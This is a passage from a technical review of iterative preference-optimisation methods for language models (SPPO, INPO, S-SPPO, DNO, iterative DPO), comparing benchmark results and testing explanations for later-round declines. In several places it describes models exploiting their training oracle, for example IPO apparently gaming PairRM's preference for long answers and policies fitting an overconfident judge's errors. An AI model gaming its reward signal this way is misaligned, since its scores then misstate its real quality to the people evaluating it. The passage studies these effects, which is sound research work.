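Here P̂ is a response's average win rate against five responses sampled from the current policy, one of which is the response itself. DPO and IPO train only the difference between the winner and the loser, so their loss can fall even when both responses become less probable. SPPO gives each response its own target, which should raise the winner's probability and lower the loser's.

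Replacing log Z with η/2 is exact only if every response wins half its comparisons. Otherwise log Z is larger than η/2, and the error can be large because Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. A response that is certain to beat the other four has P̂ = 0.9, so its target is an increase of 400 in log probability. But if the response starts with probability e^−200, its log probability can rise by at most 200, because a probability can't exceed one. Many targets are therefore impossible to reach, and η is a poor guide to how far a round moves the policy.

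One of the paper's tests is consistent with this. Estimating P̂ from two responses instead of five cut the largest possible target from 400 to 250, but the final LC win rate fell only from 28.5% to 28.3%.

SPPO's convergence theorem covers the average iterate, whose duality gap shrinks in proportion to 1/√T over T rounds. Wu and colleagues ran three rounds and evaluated the individual models rather than their average.

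### Three rounds of SPPO, DPO and IPO

The main experiment started from Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2, a chat model with 7 billion parameters. The prompts came from UltraFeedback, a collection of about 60,000 instructions, and the oracle was PairRM, a preference model with 0.4 billion parameters. Wu and colleagues divided the prompts into three parts and used one part per round. In each round the model generated five responses to every prompt, PairRM picked the best and the worst, and the model trained on these pairs for one epoch.

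The three rounds together made one pass over the prompts, so the model trained on its responses to each prompt only once. Any later change on that prompt had to come from generalisation. In the small games, by contrast, the policy circled because each update applied to the same responses as the one before. Rising scores over three such rounds are therefore weak evidence of stability.

Wu and colleagues trained their DPO and IPO baselines in the same way, changing only the loss. The table gives the results after rounds one, two and three.

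| Method | LC win rate | Raw win rate | Average length (characters) | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 17.1% | 14.7% | 1,676 | 7.51 |
| Iterative DPO | 23.8 / 24.2 / 22.3% | 20.4 / 24.5 / 23.4% | 1,723 / 2,028 / 2,189 | 7.02 / 7.06 / 7.09 |
| Iterative IPO | 23.8 / 21.1 / 20.1% | 20.8 / 23.4 / 22.5% | 1,693 / 2,660 / 2,760 | – |
| SPPO | 24.8 / 26.9 / 28.5% | 23.5 / 27.6 / 31.0% | 1,855 / 2,019 / 2,163 | 7.21 / 7.49 / 7.59 |

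On Arena-Hard, the starting model scored 12.6, and SPPO's three successive iterations scored 18.7, 20.4 and 23.3. A second SPPO run, starting from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.9% to 31.7%, 35.2% and 38.8% over three iterations.

The scores of both DPO and IPO decline, but the difference between IPO and SPPO more likely comes from how their losses behave during incomplete training than from the oscillation that theory predicts for a moving reference. SPPO also moves its reference every round and approximates the same update as iterative IPO, so if the game itself had caused IPO to deteriorate, SPPO should have been exposed to the same problem.

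Matches between the models are also evidence against cycling. With PairRM as judge, newer versions of all three methods beat older ones, and the final IPO model beat the final SPPO model. IPO's answers grew by more than 1,000 characters between the first and third rounds, and its raw win rate rose while its LC win rate fell. Wu and colleagues conclude that IPO was exploiting PairRM's bias towards long answers. This fits the pattern expected from growth in length, since PairRM, the training oracle, kept preferring newer versions.

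DPO's two-point drop in the last round could be due to chance, given that the test used 805 prompts. A clearer sign of damage is DPO's fall on GSM8K, a test of school mathematics with definite answers, from 40.3% after round one to 32.3% after round three. SPPO fell only from 43.8% to 42.7%. DPO's loss of accuracy suggests that training was eroding its mathematical ability, which can happen without a return to earlier behaviour.

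SPPO's advantage also depends on which DPO run serves as the baseline. The company Snorkel had released a model trained with three rounds of iterative DPO, starting from the same Mistral model as SPPO and using the same oracle and division of prompts. It scored 26.4% on AlpacaEval's LC measure, four points above the DPO model that Wu and colleagues trained. SPPO beat Snorkel's model by 2.1 points on that measure, which is less than the gap between the two DPO models. Its lead was 2.6 points on Arena-Hard and only 0.01 on MT-Bench.

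### What INPO adds

INPO returns to the regularised game. In Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, the symbol η stands for the inverse of the step size. With η as the step size, as elsewhere here, the loss is

INPO loss = ( log[π(y_w)/π(y_l)] − log[π_mix(y_w)/π_mix(y_l)] − η/2 )²

where π_mix is the same geometric mixture as in Nash-MD, with weight ητ on the fixed reference. INPO is thus the IPO loss with a blended reference. With ητ = 0 it reduces to IPO with a reference that moves every round, and with ητ = 1 to IPO with a fixed one. Unlike Nash-MD, it draws both responses from the current policy.

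The exact update requires the difference between two responses' win rates against the current policy. SPPO estimates such win rates by comparing every sampled response with every other. Zhang and colleagues proved that INPO can instead use a single winner-or-loser label per pair if the two responses are independent samples from the current policy, because the errors in individual labels average out and the loss has the same minimum.

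The experiment did not meet that condition. For each prompt, the model generated eight responses, and a knockout tournament of eleven comparisons selected the best and the worst for training. With pairs selected this way, the fixed target η/2 no longer averages to the difference in win rates, so the theorem does not strictly cover the procedure that produced the published scores.

### How much the fixed reference contributed

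Zhang and colleagues started from a supervised fine-tuned version of Llama-3-8B and trained it for three rounds, each with 20,000 new prompts, so this too was one pass over about 60,000 prompts. They used two oracles, a Bradley–Terry reward model and a general preference model. They also trained INPO with τ = 0, which removes the pull towards the fixed reference. The table shows the results for the final models.

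| Oracle | Method | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Starting model | 16.0% | 10.2% | 7.52 |
| Reward model | Iterative DPO | 28.3% | 24.2% | 8.22 |
| Reward model | INPO, τ = 0 | 35.4% | 33.6% | 8.10 |
| Reward model | INPO | 37.6% | 34.7% | 8.27 |
| Preference model | Iterative DPO | 28.5% | 29.6% | 8.29 |
| Preference model | SPPO | 32.8% | 29.2% | 8.26 |
| Preference model | INPO, τ = 0 | 41.6% | 36.5% | 8.31 |
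| Preference model | INPO | 42.6% | 37.8% | 8.43 |

With the preference model as oracle, INPO's LC win rate was 14.1 points above that of iterative DPO. Removing the stabiliser lowered INPO's win rate by 1.0 point, which left a lead of 13.1 points. INPO also led by 9.3 points with the reward model as oracle. Preventing cycles cannot explain that lead, because a reward model cannot produce a cycle.

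With τ = 0, INPO and SPPO both approximate plain mirror descent and differ only in how they fit the update, but INPO scored 41.6% and SPPO 32.8%. The form of the loss, the selection of training pairs and the tuning of each method therefore mattered far more in these runs than the pull towards a fixed reference.

An earlier version of the paper, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024), *Iterative Nash Policy Optimization*, reported a larger effect from the stabiliser. The LC win rate using the preference model was 41.5% with the pull and 37.5% without it, a difference of 4.0 points. The difference later fell to 1.0 point, mostly because the version without the pull scored higher. The result changed so much between two versions of the same experiment that it is hard to give either estimate much weight.

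The earlier version also reported that the pull shortened answers on AlpacaEval from an average of 3,241 characters to 3,130, which the researchers presented as a benefit of regularisation. On Arena-Hard, with the reward model as oracle, the scores were almost the same, at 34.0% with the pull and 34.1% without. Shorter answers and a modest gain on a length-controlled benchmark are useful, but both could have occurred without the policy circling. Other teams later ran INPO for more rounds, which is a harder test of its stability.

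### When the oracle is too confident

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reported in *S-SPPO* that SPPO can degenerate for a reason unrelated to its convergence theorem. They used a small text-embedding model to measure how similar SPPO's winning and losing responses were in meaning, and compared this with PairRM's verdicts. PairRM often gave one of two almost identical responses a win probability close to one. SPPO treats these probabilities as precise targets, so it trains the model to separate responses whose differences hardly matter.

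Their remedy, S-SPPO, shrinks the target as the similarity S between the two responses rises from zero to one:

P_c(y) = ½ + (1 − S) · [P̂(y ≻ π_t) − ½]

If S = 0.9, the target is a tenth of its original size. The loss also includes a term that pushes apart the model's internal representations of the winner and the loser, so that training does not make them indistinguishable.

Chen and colleagues evaluated the Llama-3-8B models that the SPPO team released and also trained their own version with the same prompts and oracle. The figures are for rounds one, two and three. The AlpacaEval scores use a newer configuration of the GPT-4 Turbo judge than the original results did.

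| Method | AlpacaEval LC | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPPO | 35.7 / 42.2 / 44.8% | 31.0 / 30.1 / 29.8 | 8.01 / 7.97 / 7.93 |
| S-SPPO | 38.2 / 44.8 / 47.5% | 30.0 / 30.6 / 31.5 | 8.03 / 8.21 / 8.22 |

The paper overstates SPPO's 1.2-point loss on Arena-Hard by calling it a severe collapse. With 500 prompts and a win rate near 30%, sampling error alone is about two points. SPPO's MT-Bench score fell by 0.08 on a ten-point scale, entirely because grades for the second turn of each conversation fell from 7.73 to 7.49. First-turn grades rose from 8.29 to 8.36. SPPO's AlpacaEval score rose every round, and the Mistral version, trained with the same overconfident oracle, improved every round on all three benchmarks.

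The correction itself seems to help. Shrinking the targets alone raised the final LC win rate from 44.8% to 46.2%, the additional term alone raised it to 45.2%, and the two together raised it to 47.5%. S-SPPO's answers were about 7% longer, but the LC measure at least partly adjusts for that. Because the correction also makes the average target smaller, some of the benefit could come simply from smaller updates. Running plain SPPO with a smaller η would separate the two effects.

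This failure is better described as the policy fitting the oracle's errors than as cycling. Overconfidence can mislead training even when the oracle ranks all responses consistently, and the reported scores don't show earlier behaviour returning. Overconfident verdicts could still create small cycles. If an oracle picked the winner of each pair at random among three near-identical responses, its verdicts would form a cycle one time in four, and high confidence would make the policy rotate faster. Because the responses mean almost the same thing, this rotation would hardly affect a benchmark score.

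## An independent re-implementation: Direct Nash Optimization

Most of the results so far come from the teams that designed the methods. In *Aligning Language Models with General Preferences*, Tsai, Nanda and colleagues (2026) independently rebuilt Direct Nash Optimization (DNO) from its published description and tested it on other models. DNO has no fixed reference, so nothing in its basic update would stop it from circling in a cyclic game. In practice, it also trains again on comparisons from earlier rounds, and Tsai and colleagues measured the effect of removing them.

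### From mirror descent to filtered DPO

Rosset, Cheng and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Nash Optimization*, fit the mirror-descent step by logistic regression on pairs of responses. For responses y₁ and y₂, let m be the change in their log probability ratio, log[π(y₁)/π_t(y₁)] − log[π(y₂)/π_t(y₂)]. With η as the step size, the loss is

DNO loss = −q · log σ(m/η) − (1 − q) · log σ(−m/η)

where q = σ( P(y₁ ≻ π_t) − P(y₂ ≻ π_t) )

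The loss is smallest when m equals η times the difference between the two win rates, which is exactly the mirror-descent change. The normalising constant cancels, so DNO does not need SPPO's approximation of it.

As with SPPO, the convergence guarantee applies only to the average iterate, but the practical algorithm returns the checkpoint that does best on validation data. Tsai and colleagues also evaluated only single checkpoints, so their experiments do not test the average iterate.

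Rosset and colleagues argue that the individual models improve steadily too, because an exact update satisfies

P(π_{t+1} ≻ π_t) ≥ ½ + KL(π_{t+1} ‖ π_t)/η

Each new policy therefore beats its predecessor, but this also happens when policies cycle. In the three-response game, the policy produced by the outward mirror-descent step wins 50.9% of comparisons against the one it replaces. Rosset and colleagues also outline a version with a fixed reference and a last-iterate guarantee, but they did not use it in their experiments.

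The practical variant, DNO-Prct, is a form of iterative DPO. In each round, the current model writes five responses to every prompt, and a stronger teacher model writes a sixth. An annotator, usually the teacher, scores all six from 0 to 6 against a written rubric. Responses that score at least 5 become winners, and each winner forms a pair with every response that scores at least two points lower. Training uses these pairs and some from earlier rounds, with the DPO loss and the current model as the reference.

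The DPO loss corresponds to q = 1, but win rates lie between 0 and 1, so the true q cannot exceed σ(1), or about 0.73. Rosset and colleagues close this gap by rescaling the win rates, which pushes q towards 1 for pairs with a large difference, and by discarding the other pairs. Tsai and colleagues point out that a two-point difference on a rubric is not a calibrated difference in win rates. The size of the mirror-descent step in one round of DNO-Prct is therefore unknown.

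The rubric also limits what the experiments can show about cycles. As with a reward model, each response in a query gets a single score, so the labels for those six responses cannot form a cycle. Cycles could arise only between rounds, if the annotator scored similar responses differently depending on the other responses in the query. The annotator may have done this in the Llama run described below, where the average score of the teacher's responses fell from 4.86 to 4.26 over three rounds, although the teacher had written them all in advance. But the prompts also differed between rounds, which could explain the fall equally well. Tsai and colleagues acknowledge that they never tested how the method handles intransitive preferences.

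The largest original run raised a 7-billion-parameter model's length-controlled win rate from 10.8% to 33.1% over six rounds of about 100,000 prompts each, with GPT-4 Turbo as teacher and annotator. The abstract gives a larger gain, from 7% to 33%, because it compares a raw starting score with a length-controlled final one.

### Three rounds on two models

Tsai and colleagues published their study in November 2026 but ran the experiments in the second half of 2024. They started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1 and divided the UltraFeedback prompts into three parts, one per round. GPT-4o wrote the teacher responses and scored all the candidates. It also judged the final evaluation, which compared the models' responses to the AlpacaEval prompts with those of GPT-4o itself and the older GPT-4-0613. The scores therefore cannot be compared with public AlpacaEval results.

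| Model | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, start | 31.7 / 35.5% | 49.6 / 62.2% | 2,237 |
| Round 1 | 39.0 / 43.0% | 61.4 / 68.5% | 3,281 |
| Round 2 | 41.6 / 44.7% | 64.9 / 71.4% | 3,626 |
| Round 3 | 45.3 / 48.3% | 70.2 / 74.6% | 3,786 |
| Mistral, start | 6.8 / 5.5% | 18.4 / 18.7% | 1,375 |
| Round 1 | 9.9 / 10.6% | 33.6 / 35.1% | 2,424 |
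| Round 2 | 13.6 / 13.5% | 38.7 / 40.2% | 5,365 |
| Round 3 | 18.4 / 18.5% | 38.2 / 37.9% | 7,506 |

The gains are large on both models, so the original result was not specific to one starting model. Three epochs of offline DPO on existing UltraFeedback responses reached 37.0% for Llama and 7.1% for Mistral against GPT-4o, well below DNO's final scores. But against GPT-4-0613, offline DPO gave Llama an LC win rate of 66.4%, higher than DNO's in either of its first two rounds. Tsai and colleagues also did their own runs of SPPO and online DPO, which finished slightly below the starting model. They had tuned only the learning rate for these two methods and draw no conclusion about them.

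The only decline came in Mistral's last round, when its raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell by 2.3 points, about one standard error of the difference between two such evaluations. Its score against GPT-4o rose by five points in the same round. Tsai and colleagues suggest, but have not tested, that training on GPT-4o's responses made Mistral's answers resemble GPT-4o's, and that the judge may reward this resemblance differently depending on the opponent. Mistral's answers also grew by another 2,100 characters in that round, which is a second possible explanation. Neither explanation requires a cycle, and Tsai and colleagues did not run the matches between checkpoints that could reveal one.

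In a second set of runs, a larger open-weight model from the student's family replaced GPT-4o as annotator. With Llama 3.1 70B, the Llama student's LC win rate against GPT-4o went from 37.4% to 40.0% and then 40.1%, which preserves 62% of the gain obtained with GPT-4o as annotator. With Mistral Large 2, the Mistral student's win rate reached 16.4% in the first round, dropped to 14.3% and returned to 16.3%. Its win rate against GPT-4-0613 stayed between 38.7% and 39.2% throughout.

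The fall and recovery are weak evidence of oscillation, because the swing is about two points and follows the average length of the answers, which was 8,264, 5,365 and then 7,699 characters. (The middle figure matches the one for round two of the GPT-4o run, so one of them may be a copying error.) Mistral Large also formatted its scores inconsistently, and the program discards replies it cannot read. The researchers did not count how many training pairs they lost this way, so a shortage of usable data could have flattened the curve.

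### The ablations and the length correction

Tsai and colleagues removed parts of the procedure one at a time to find out which ones matter, using Llama with GPT-4o as annotator. They trained these models in a separate configuration, so the full procedure's scores are slightly different here. The last two runs began with supervised fine-tuning on UltraFeedback.

| Variant, after three rounds | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4o | LC / raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 | Average length (characters) |
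|---|---|---|---|
| Full procedure | 43.9 / 41.8% | 69.5 / 64.2% | 5,324 |
| No teacher responses | 37.0 / 40.9% | 55.4 / 66.2% | 2,648 |
| Teacher always wins | 35.2 / 42.0% | 50.3 / 66.8% | 3,207 |
| Only pairs the teacher wins | 38.0 / 38.6% | 60.2 / 60.5% | 4,802 |
| Fine-tuning, then full procedure | 44.9 / 45.1% | 69.0 / 69.3% | 4,342 |
| Fine-tuning, then no replay | 35.0 / 41.6% | 50.1 / 67.5% | 2,489 |

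On the LC measure, every component seems to matter. The "teacher always wins" rule marks the teacher's response as better even when the annotator preferred the student's, which happens more often as the student improves. This rule lowers the score by 9 points against GPT-4o and 19 against GPT-4-0613. Accepting only pairs in which the teacher scored higher lowers it by 6 and 9 points, respectively. Rosset and colleagues found the same order among these rules.

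Without the length correction, however, three of the four reduced variants have a higher (raw) win rate against GPT-4-0613 than the full procedure. The correction left this win rate almost unchanged or raised it by up to 5 points for the three models whose answers average more than 4,000 characters, but lowered it by 11 to 17 points for the three models with shorter answers. This is strange, because if the judge simply favoured long answers, the correction should lower the scores of the models with the longest answers most.

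A possible reason is that Dubois and colleagues estimate the effect of length separately for each model. If a model sometimes writes runaway answers that lose, the regression estimates little or no benefit from length and so subtracts little. In the main Llama run, about 5% of the final answers reached or nearly reached the generation limit. The regression also passes the length difference through a function that levels off, so it barely distinguishes very long answers from extremely long ones. *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) adds that the estimate can be poor when a model does not produce both short and long responses, and AlpacaEval does not check whether it does. The full procedure may still produce better answers at equal length. Comparing answers of similar length would settle this, but Tsai and colleagues say they did not make this comparison.

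Another pair of runs shows how fragile the LC differences are. Tsai and colleagues varied the minimum score margin from one to five points, using separate scripts and a cap on training steps. The run with a margin of two, the same as in the table's full procedure, has nearly the same raw win rate against GPT-4o (42.9%), but its LC win rate is 37.7% instead of 43.9%, and its answers average 2,931 characters instead of 5,324. The change in setup thus moved the LC score by about as much as removing a component did. They trained each configuration only once, so the normal variation between runs is unknown. Switching between two learning rates also moved win rates by 5 to 10 points.

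In the margin experiment, length-controlled win rates stayed between 36.6% and 39.0%, even though the number of selected pairs fell from 148,764 at a margin of one to 1,815 at a margin of five. Sampling one, three, five or seven responses per prompt gave win rates between 43.9% and 46.0%, with no trend. If a few thousand pairs are enough for most of the gain, much of that gain is probably a quick change in style or format that doesn't require a long sequence of game-like updates.

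### What replaying old pairs does

In DNO-Prct, each round reuses at most 30% of the training pairs from the round before, 15% from the one before that, and so on. Rosset and colleagues added this replay to keep new policies from returning to past bad behaviour. Removing it is the ablation most directly relevant to oscillation.

The fair comparison is between the last two rows of the table, because both runs started from the fine-tuned model. Without replay, the LC win rate was 9.9 points lower against GPT-4o and 18.9 points lower against GPT-4-0613. Tsai and colleagues hypothesise that a model which no longer sees the old pairs returns to behaviour that earlier rounds had penalised. They observed only the final scores and did not check the answers for that behaviour.

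Most of the loss comes from the length correction. The raw win rates were only 3.5 and 1.9 points lower, and those differences could be due to chance. The run with replay shows the same effect between its second and third rounds. Its raw win rate against GPT-4-0613 fell from 72.4% to 69.3% and its answers grew from 2,285 to 4,342 characters, but its LC win rate rose from 55.1% to 69.0%. Much of the apparent benefit of replay could therefore reflect whatever made the answers longer in the last round.

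Removing replay also reduces the amount of training. New pairs become scarcer as the model improves, so old pairs make up a growing share of the data. In the main Mistral run, the third round produced 27,261 new pairs, and the replay rule could have added up to about 30,600 old ones, so a run without replay may make only half as many updates in its final round. Replacing the old pairs with an equal number of new ones would separate the effect of reusing old pairs from the effect of more training.

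Replay resembles *fictitious self-play*, which trains an agent against a mixture of its past versions. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes this as a way to prevent the cycles that plain self-play can produce. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) includes versions that give older opponents less weight, much like the declining percentages in DNO-Prct. But unlike fictitious self-play, DNO-Prct never compares a new response with an old one. It reuses old responses with their original verdicts.

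A small calculation suggests that this difference matters. Suppose an exact mirror-descent update gives weight 1 − w to the current win rates and w to those of the previous round. Near the Nash policy of a cyclic game with rotation speed ω, and for small steps, each update multiplies the squared size of a deviation by about

1 + (1 + 2w) · (ηω)²

Without replay, w is zero. A positive w makes the policy spiral outwards faster, because the older win rates push it in an outdated direction. Optimistic updates correspond to w = −1, which makes the policy spiral inwards instead. The calculation assumes that every update covers the same responses, whereas replay in DNO-Prct brings back prompts that the new round does not contain. Even so, the calculation is a reason to doubt that replay works by damping a rotation.

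Ordinary forgetting is a simpler explanation than cycling for any real benefit from replay. A network trained only on new data can lose what it learned from old data, even when all the preferences are consistent. Giving the first round's prompts to every checkpoint would show whether responses like the rejected ones return. Matches between all the checkpoints, with and without replay, would help distinguish forgetting from cycling. Tsai and colleagues reported only the final scores of the run without replay, so we don't know when it fell behind.

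### When the teacher is also the judge

A separate problem is that GPT-4o both wrote some of the training responses and scored the trained model. In the main runs, its responses won in 23% to 67% of each round's new pairs. If the trained model picks up GPT-4o's style and GPT-4o rates that style higher, the score rises without any improvement in quality.

Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this kind of bias in *Preference Leakage*. They trained copies of a student model on data from different large models, then had those large models judge the students against each other. Their leakage score is the percentage by which a judge's win rate for its own student exceeds the average of the two judges' win rates for that student. When GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote the responses for supervised fine-tuning of Mistral-7B, the score averaged 23.6%. It was close to zero for GPT-4o paired with Llama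 3.3, so the size of the bias depends heavily on the pair of judges.

Tsai and colleagues cite the figure of about 24% as a warning about their own results. But DNO uses the DPO loss. In Li and colleagues' DPO experiment, where the large models only chose between the student's responses, the score was 5.2%, and 2.7% on AlpacaEval 2.0. DNO is somewhere between these cases because the teacher supplies both judgments and responses.

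The runs with open-weight annotators do not resolve the question. The Llama student gained 8.4 LC points against GPT-4o when Llama 3.1 70B was the annotator and 13.6 when GPT-4o was. The difference could come from better scoring by GPT-4o or from the judge's bias towards students it had helped to train. Tsai and colleagues also did not record which model wrote the teacher responses in the open-weight runs.

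This bias could also hide a decline. If each round makes the answers more like GPT-4o's, GPT-4o can keep rating them higher after their quality has stopped improving. Evaluating all three checkpoints with a judge from another model family would show whether the steady rise in the Llama run is real.

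## Iterative DPO beyond the second or third round

In the three-response game, iterative DPO jumped from one nearly deterministic policy to another. On language models, several teams have found that it improves for two rounds and then stalls or gets worse. On a benchmark, this could look like the start of a cycle. The teams whose scores fell did not compare the later checkpoints head-to-head with the earlier ones, which would have given the most direct evidence. Most of them did use an oracle that gives every response a single score, which narrows the possible explanations because labels from one fixed set of scores cannot form a cycle.

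### A fall that depended on label noise

The clearest recent case is in *TPMM-DPO*, where Fu and Xue (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B and then ran three rounds of DPO with τ = 0.1 on the same 12,000 training examples from Anthropic's helpfulness data (HH). After each round, the current model answered the prompts again and a reward model, UltraRM-13B, scored the answers to form new pairs. Fu and Xue swapped the winner and the loser in 10% of pairs in every round to imitate annotators' mistakes.

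The experiment compared three reference models for the later rounds: the latest model, a simple average of all the models so far, and an average with learned weights. GPT-4.1-nano judged the answers against those of the fine-tuned starting model. The length-controlled (LC) win rate is against GPT-4.1-nano's own responses, so it is not an AlpacaEval score. The table gives results after rounds two and three.

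| Reference | Win rate, HH | UltraRM score, HH | Win rate, UltraFeedback | LC win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest model | 61.5 / 59.7% | 0.621 / 0.589 | 57.4 / 51.1% | 28.7 / 23.4% |
| Simple average | 62.4 / 63.7% | 0.643 / 0.629 | 57.0 / 57.2% | – / 31.6% |
| Learned weights | 62.9 / 68.4% | 0.671 / 0.681 | 57.6 / 58.7% | – / 38.8% |

With 1,000 test prompts, the 1.8-point drop on HH could be due to chance. The 6.3-point drop on UltraFeedback, whose prompts the model had not trained on, is probably real.

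Fu and Xue attribute the decline to accumulated label noise and over-optimisation. The evidence for noise is good. Without swapped labels, ordinary iterative DPO rose in all three rounds, from 58.2% to 62.0% and 63.9%, although it reused the same prompts, so prompt exhaustion alone did not cause the decline. rDPO, a DPO loss that corrects for the expected share of wrong labels, reached 65.9% with the noise present and without merging.

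Over-optimisation in the usual sense fits the results less well. A policy that exploits its oracle's errors should keep scoring higher on that oracle, but here the UltraRM score fell in round three to below its round-one level of 0.613. Cycling is also unlikely, because UltraRM ranks all responses consistently, and even with random swaps in 10% of pairs, the higher-scoring response is still more likely to be preferred in any comparison. The paper uses "training oscillation" to mean swings in reward margins and performance, and its results do not show earlier behaviour returning. Fu and Xue also mention length bias, but do not report the answer lengths needed to check it.

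They also ran the experiment with 30%, 50% and 70% of labels swapped. At 70%, most labels favour the worse response, so any method that learns from them should deteriorate. The decline from 49.2% to 42.8% in that run is therefore not evidence that errors accumulate.

### What the success of merging implies

Merging averages the parameters of several models:

θ_merged = Σ α_t · θ_t, with all α_t ≥ 0 and Σ α_t = 1

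The program freezes the old checkpoints and trains only their merging weights α_t, so that the merged model gives winning responses a higher probability than losing ones. A bonus for spreading the weights keeps one checkpoint from getting all the weight. The merged model then serves as the reference for the next DPO round, and the final output is the policy at the end of round three.

Without the spreading bonus, the weights settled almost entirely on one checkpoint, and the final win rate on HH was 63.0% instead of 68.4%. With a very strong bonus, the weights became nearly equal and the win rate was 64.8%, close to the 63.7% of the simple average. Fu and Xue chose the best setting from these same win rates, which probably makes it look slightly better than it is.

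Most of learned merging's benefit appears even without the round-three decline. With clean labels, there was no decline, and learned merging still finished at 70.8%, 6.9 points above ordinary iterative DPO. With 10% noise, its lead was 8.7 points, so roughly four-fifths of that lead was already present with clean labels.

If averaging checkpoints fixed the problem, that would not identify the cause either. When the checkpoints are close together, averaging their parameters is roughly like taking a geometric mixture of their output probabilities. Chen and colleagues use such a mixture to model a partly moving reference in their analysis of the IPO loop, where a smaller weight α on the current policy reduces both oscillation and collapse. In their simulations, raising α from 0.45 to 0.9 was enough to make one cyclic matrix oscillate. On a transitive matrix, α = 0.95 put all the probability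 on the best response. An averaged reference should help in both cases, and it may also help with noisy labels, because the newest errors would not determine the whole reference.

Their formula gives a reason to doubt that averaging would have stopped a strong rotation here. One example is a symmetric three-response cycle in which each response beats the next with probability 0.8. With τ = 0.1, only fresh samples, and equal weight on the current and starting policies, the left-hand side of the instability condition is 0.25 + 3 = 3.25, above the threshold of 1. The comparison is rough because the formula assumes exact IPO updates, which short DPO rounds are not.

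### When answers grow too long

The cause is much easier to identify in an earlier case. *Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) trained the 7-billion-parameter chat model openchat-3.5 for three rounds, with the reward model Starling-RM-34B as oracle. Its raw AlpacaEval win rate and answer length both rose quickly. By round three, its answers averaged about 5,600 characters, against 2,000 for GPT-4, and its length-controlled (LC) win rate was only 12%.

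Their remedy adds the difference in length, measured in tokens, to the DPO margin:

Length-regularised loss = −log σ( τ · [h(y_w) − h(y_l)] + 0.02 · (|y_w| − |y_l|) )

At the start of a round, the first term is zero because the policy and the reference are the same model. If the winner is 100 tokens longer than the loser, the second term equals 2 and the pair has only about a quarter of its normal effect on the update. If the winner is 100 tokens shorter, the effect is about 1.8 times normal, so the model learns most from pairs whose winner is shorter than the loser.

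Liu and colleagues applied the penalty from the second round on. The LC win rate rose from 29.4% to 42.1% and then 50.5%, while the average length stayed near 2,000 characters. They used the same values of τ with and without the penalty, so the comparison is close to a controlled test, and it supports growth in length as the explanation. So does the unpenalised run, in which the raw and LC win rates moved apart. The oracle is a reward model, which also rules out cycling.

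The 12% figure needs some caution because the length correction is unreliable for a model that rarely gives short answers. It shows that the answers had become bloated, but it is a poor measure of how good shorter ones would have been. The penalty did not prevent every loss. Accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, fell from 73.7% after round one to 65.8% after round three, even as the LC win rate in the same run kept rising.

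A model can improve even as its answers get longer. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), a model based on Llama 2 70B judged its own responses, and its average answer grew from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552 characters over three successive models. Human evaluators preferred each successive model to the fine-tuned baseline by a wider margin.

Fresh prompts do not stop responses from growing longer. In *AIPO* (Shen, Wang and colleagues, 2024), the current model wrote new instructions in every round. Splitting a fixed amount of data into more, shorter rounds gave better results, but iterative training made excessive length worse. The problem was severe in two versions of Mistral-7B-Instruct and generally milder in stronger starting models.

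Shen and colleagues suspect the training pairs are the cause. When the current model writes both responses, they are nearly alike, with an average similarity of 0.86 on an automatic measure, compared with 0.64 for UltraFeedback pairs written by other models. This makes them hard for the oracle to rank, but the DPO loss still pushes their probabilities apart.

The remedy tested in AIPO gives the reference model slightly more weight. Let s be the log probability of the winning response minus that of the losing one. DPO trains the policy's s to exceed the reference's s. AIPO first multiplies the reference's s by a constant, from 1.03 to 1.07 in the settings tried, and adds a term that keeps winning responses probable. Models trained this way performed better than DPO models at the same answer length.

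This result does not confirm that similar pairs were the cause, because the new loss works partly as a length penalty. Longer responses have lower total log probabilities, so the reference's s tends to be higher when the winner is the shorter response (the correlation between s and the winner's extra length was −0.47). The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the loss does more than penalise length.

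AIPO is also the only case here whose oracle, PairRM, compares responses directly and could in principle prefer them in a cycle. Shen and colleagues did not test whether it does. For comparisons with other methods, they used the checkpoint that scored best on Arena-Hard, so those comparisons would not show any later decline.

### Reused prompts

Two other studies give a shortage of useful prompts as the cause. The first, *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2024), introduces a method called DICE. DICE uses no external oracle and starts from a model that has already had one round of DPO. It scores a response by τ times the log ratio of its probabilities under the latest model and the previous one, minus a length penalty. The main experiments ran for two rounds, and results improved in both. An appendix adds a third round, shown here with a baseline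 in which the model grades its own answers from 0 to 5.

| Starting model and oracle | LC win rate, start and rounds 1–3 | Raw win rate, start and rounds 1–3 |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr, DICE | 12.7 / 19.0 / 20.7 / 14.0% | 10.7 / 17.7 / 20.2 / 15.3% |
| Zephyr, self-grading | 12.7 / 15.4 / 14.1 / 14.0% | 10.7 / 17.8 / 17.9 / 17.2% |
| Llama-3-8B, DICE | 18.2 / 25.1 / 27.6 / 20.6% | 15.5 / 25.8 / 31.0 / 26.2% |
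| Llama-3-8B, self-grading | 18.2 / 20.3 / 21.8 / 16.9% | 15.5 / 21.3 / 22.4 / 19.8% |

DICE lost almost seven LC points in round three on both models. Its raw win rates also fell, by nearly five points, so longer responses cannot fully explain the drop. Chen and colleagues point out that every round used the same 10,000 or so prompts. They suggest that using different prompts in each round might reduce the drop, but they did not test this.

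Over-optimisation is at least as plausible for DICE. If a round fitted its scores perfectly, the log ratio between the new model and the old one would reproduce those scores, up to a constant. The next round would then train the model on the same preferences again, changed only by the length penalty. On 500 pairs from the first round, the scores agreed with GPT-4o's choice only 69.8% of the time, so repeating them would magnify their errors along with the useful part. Measuring the agreement again in round three would have been an easy way to check for this.

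The self-grading baseline also declined on Llama-3-8B, by 4.9 LC points. It uses the same fixed prompts as DICE and also has no outside judge, so its decline does not help distinguish between the two explanations.

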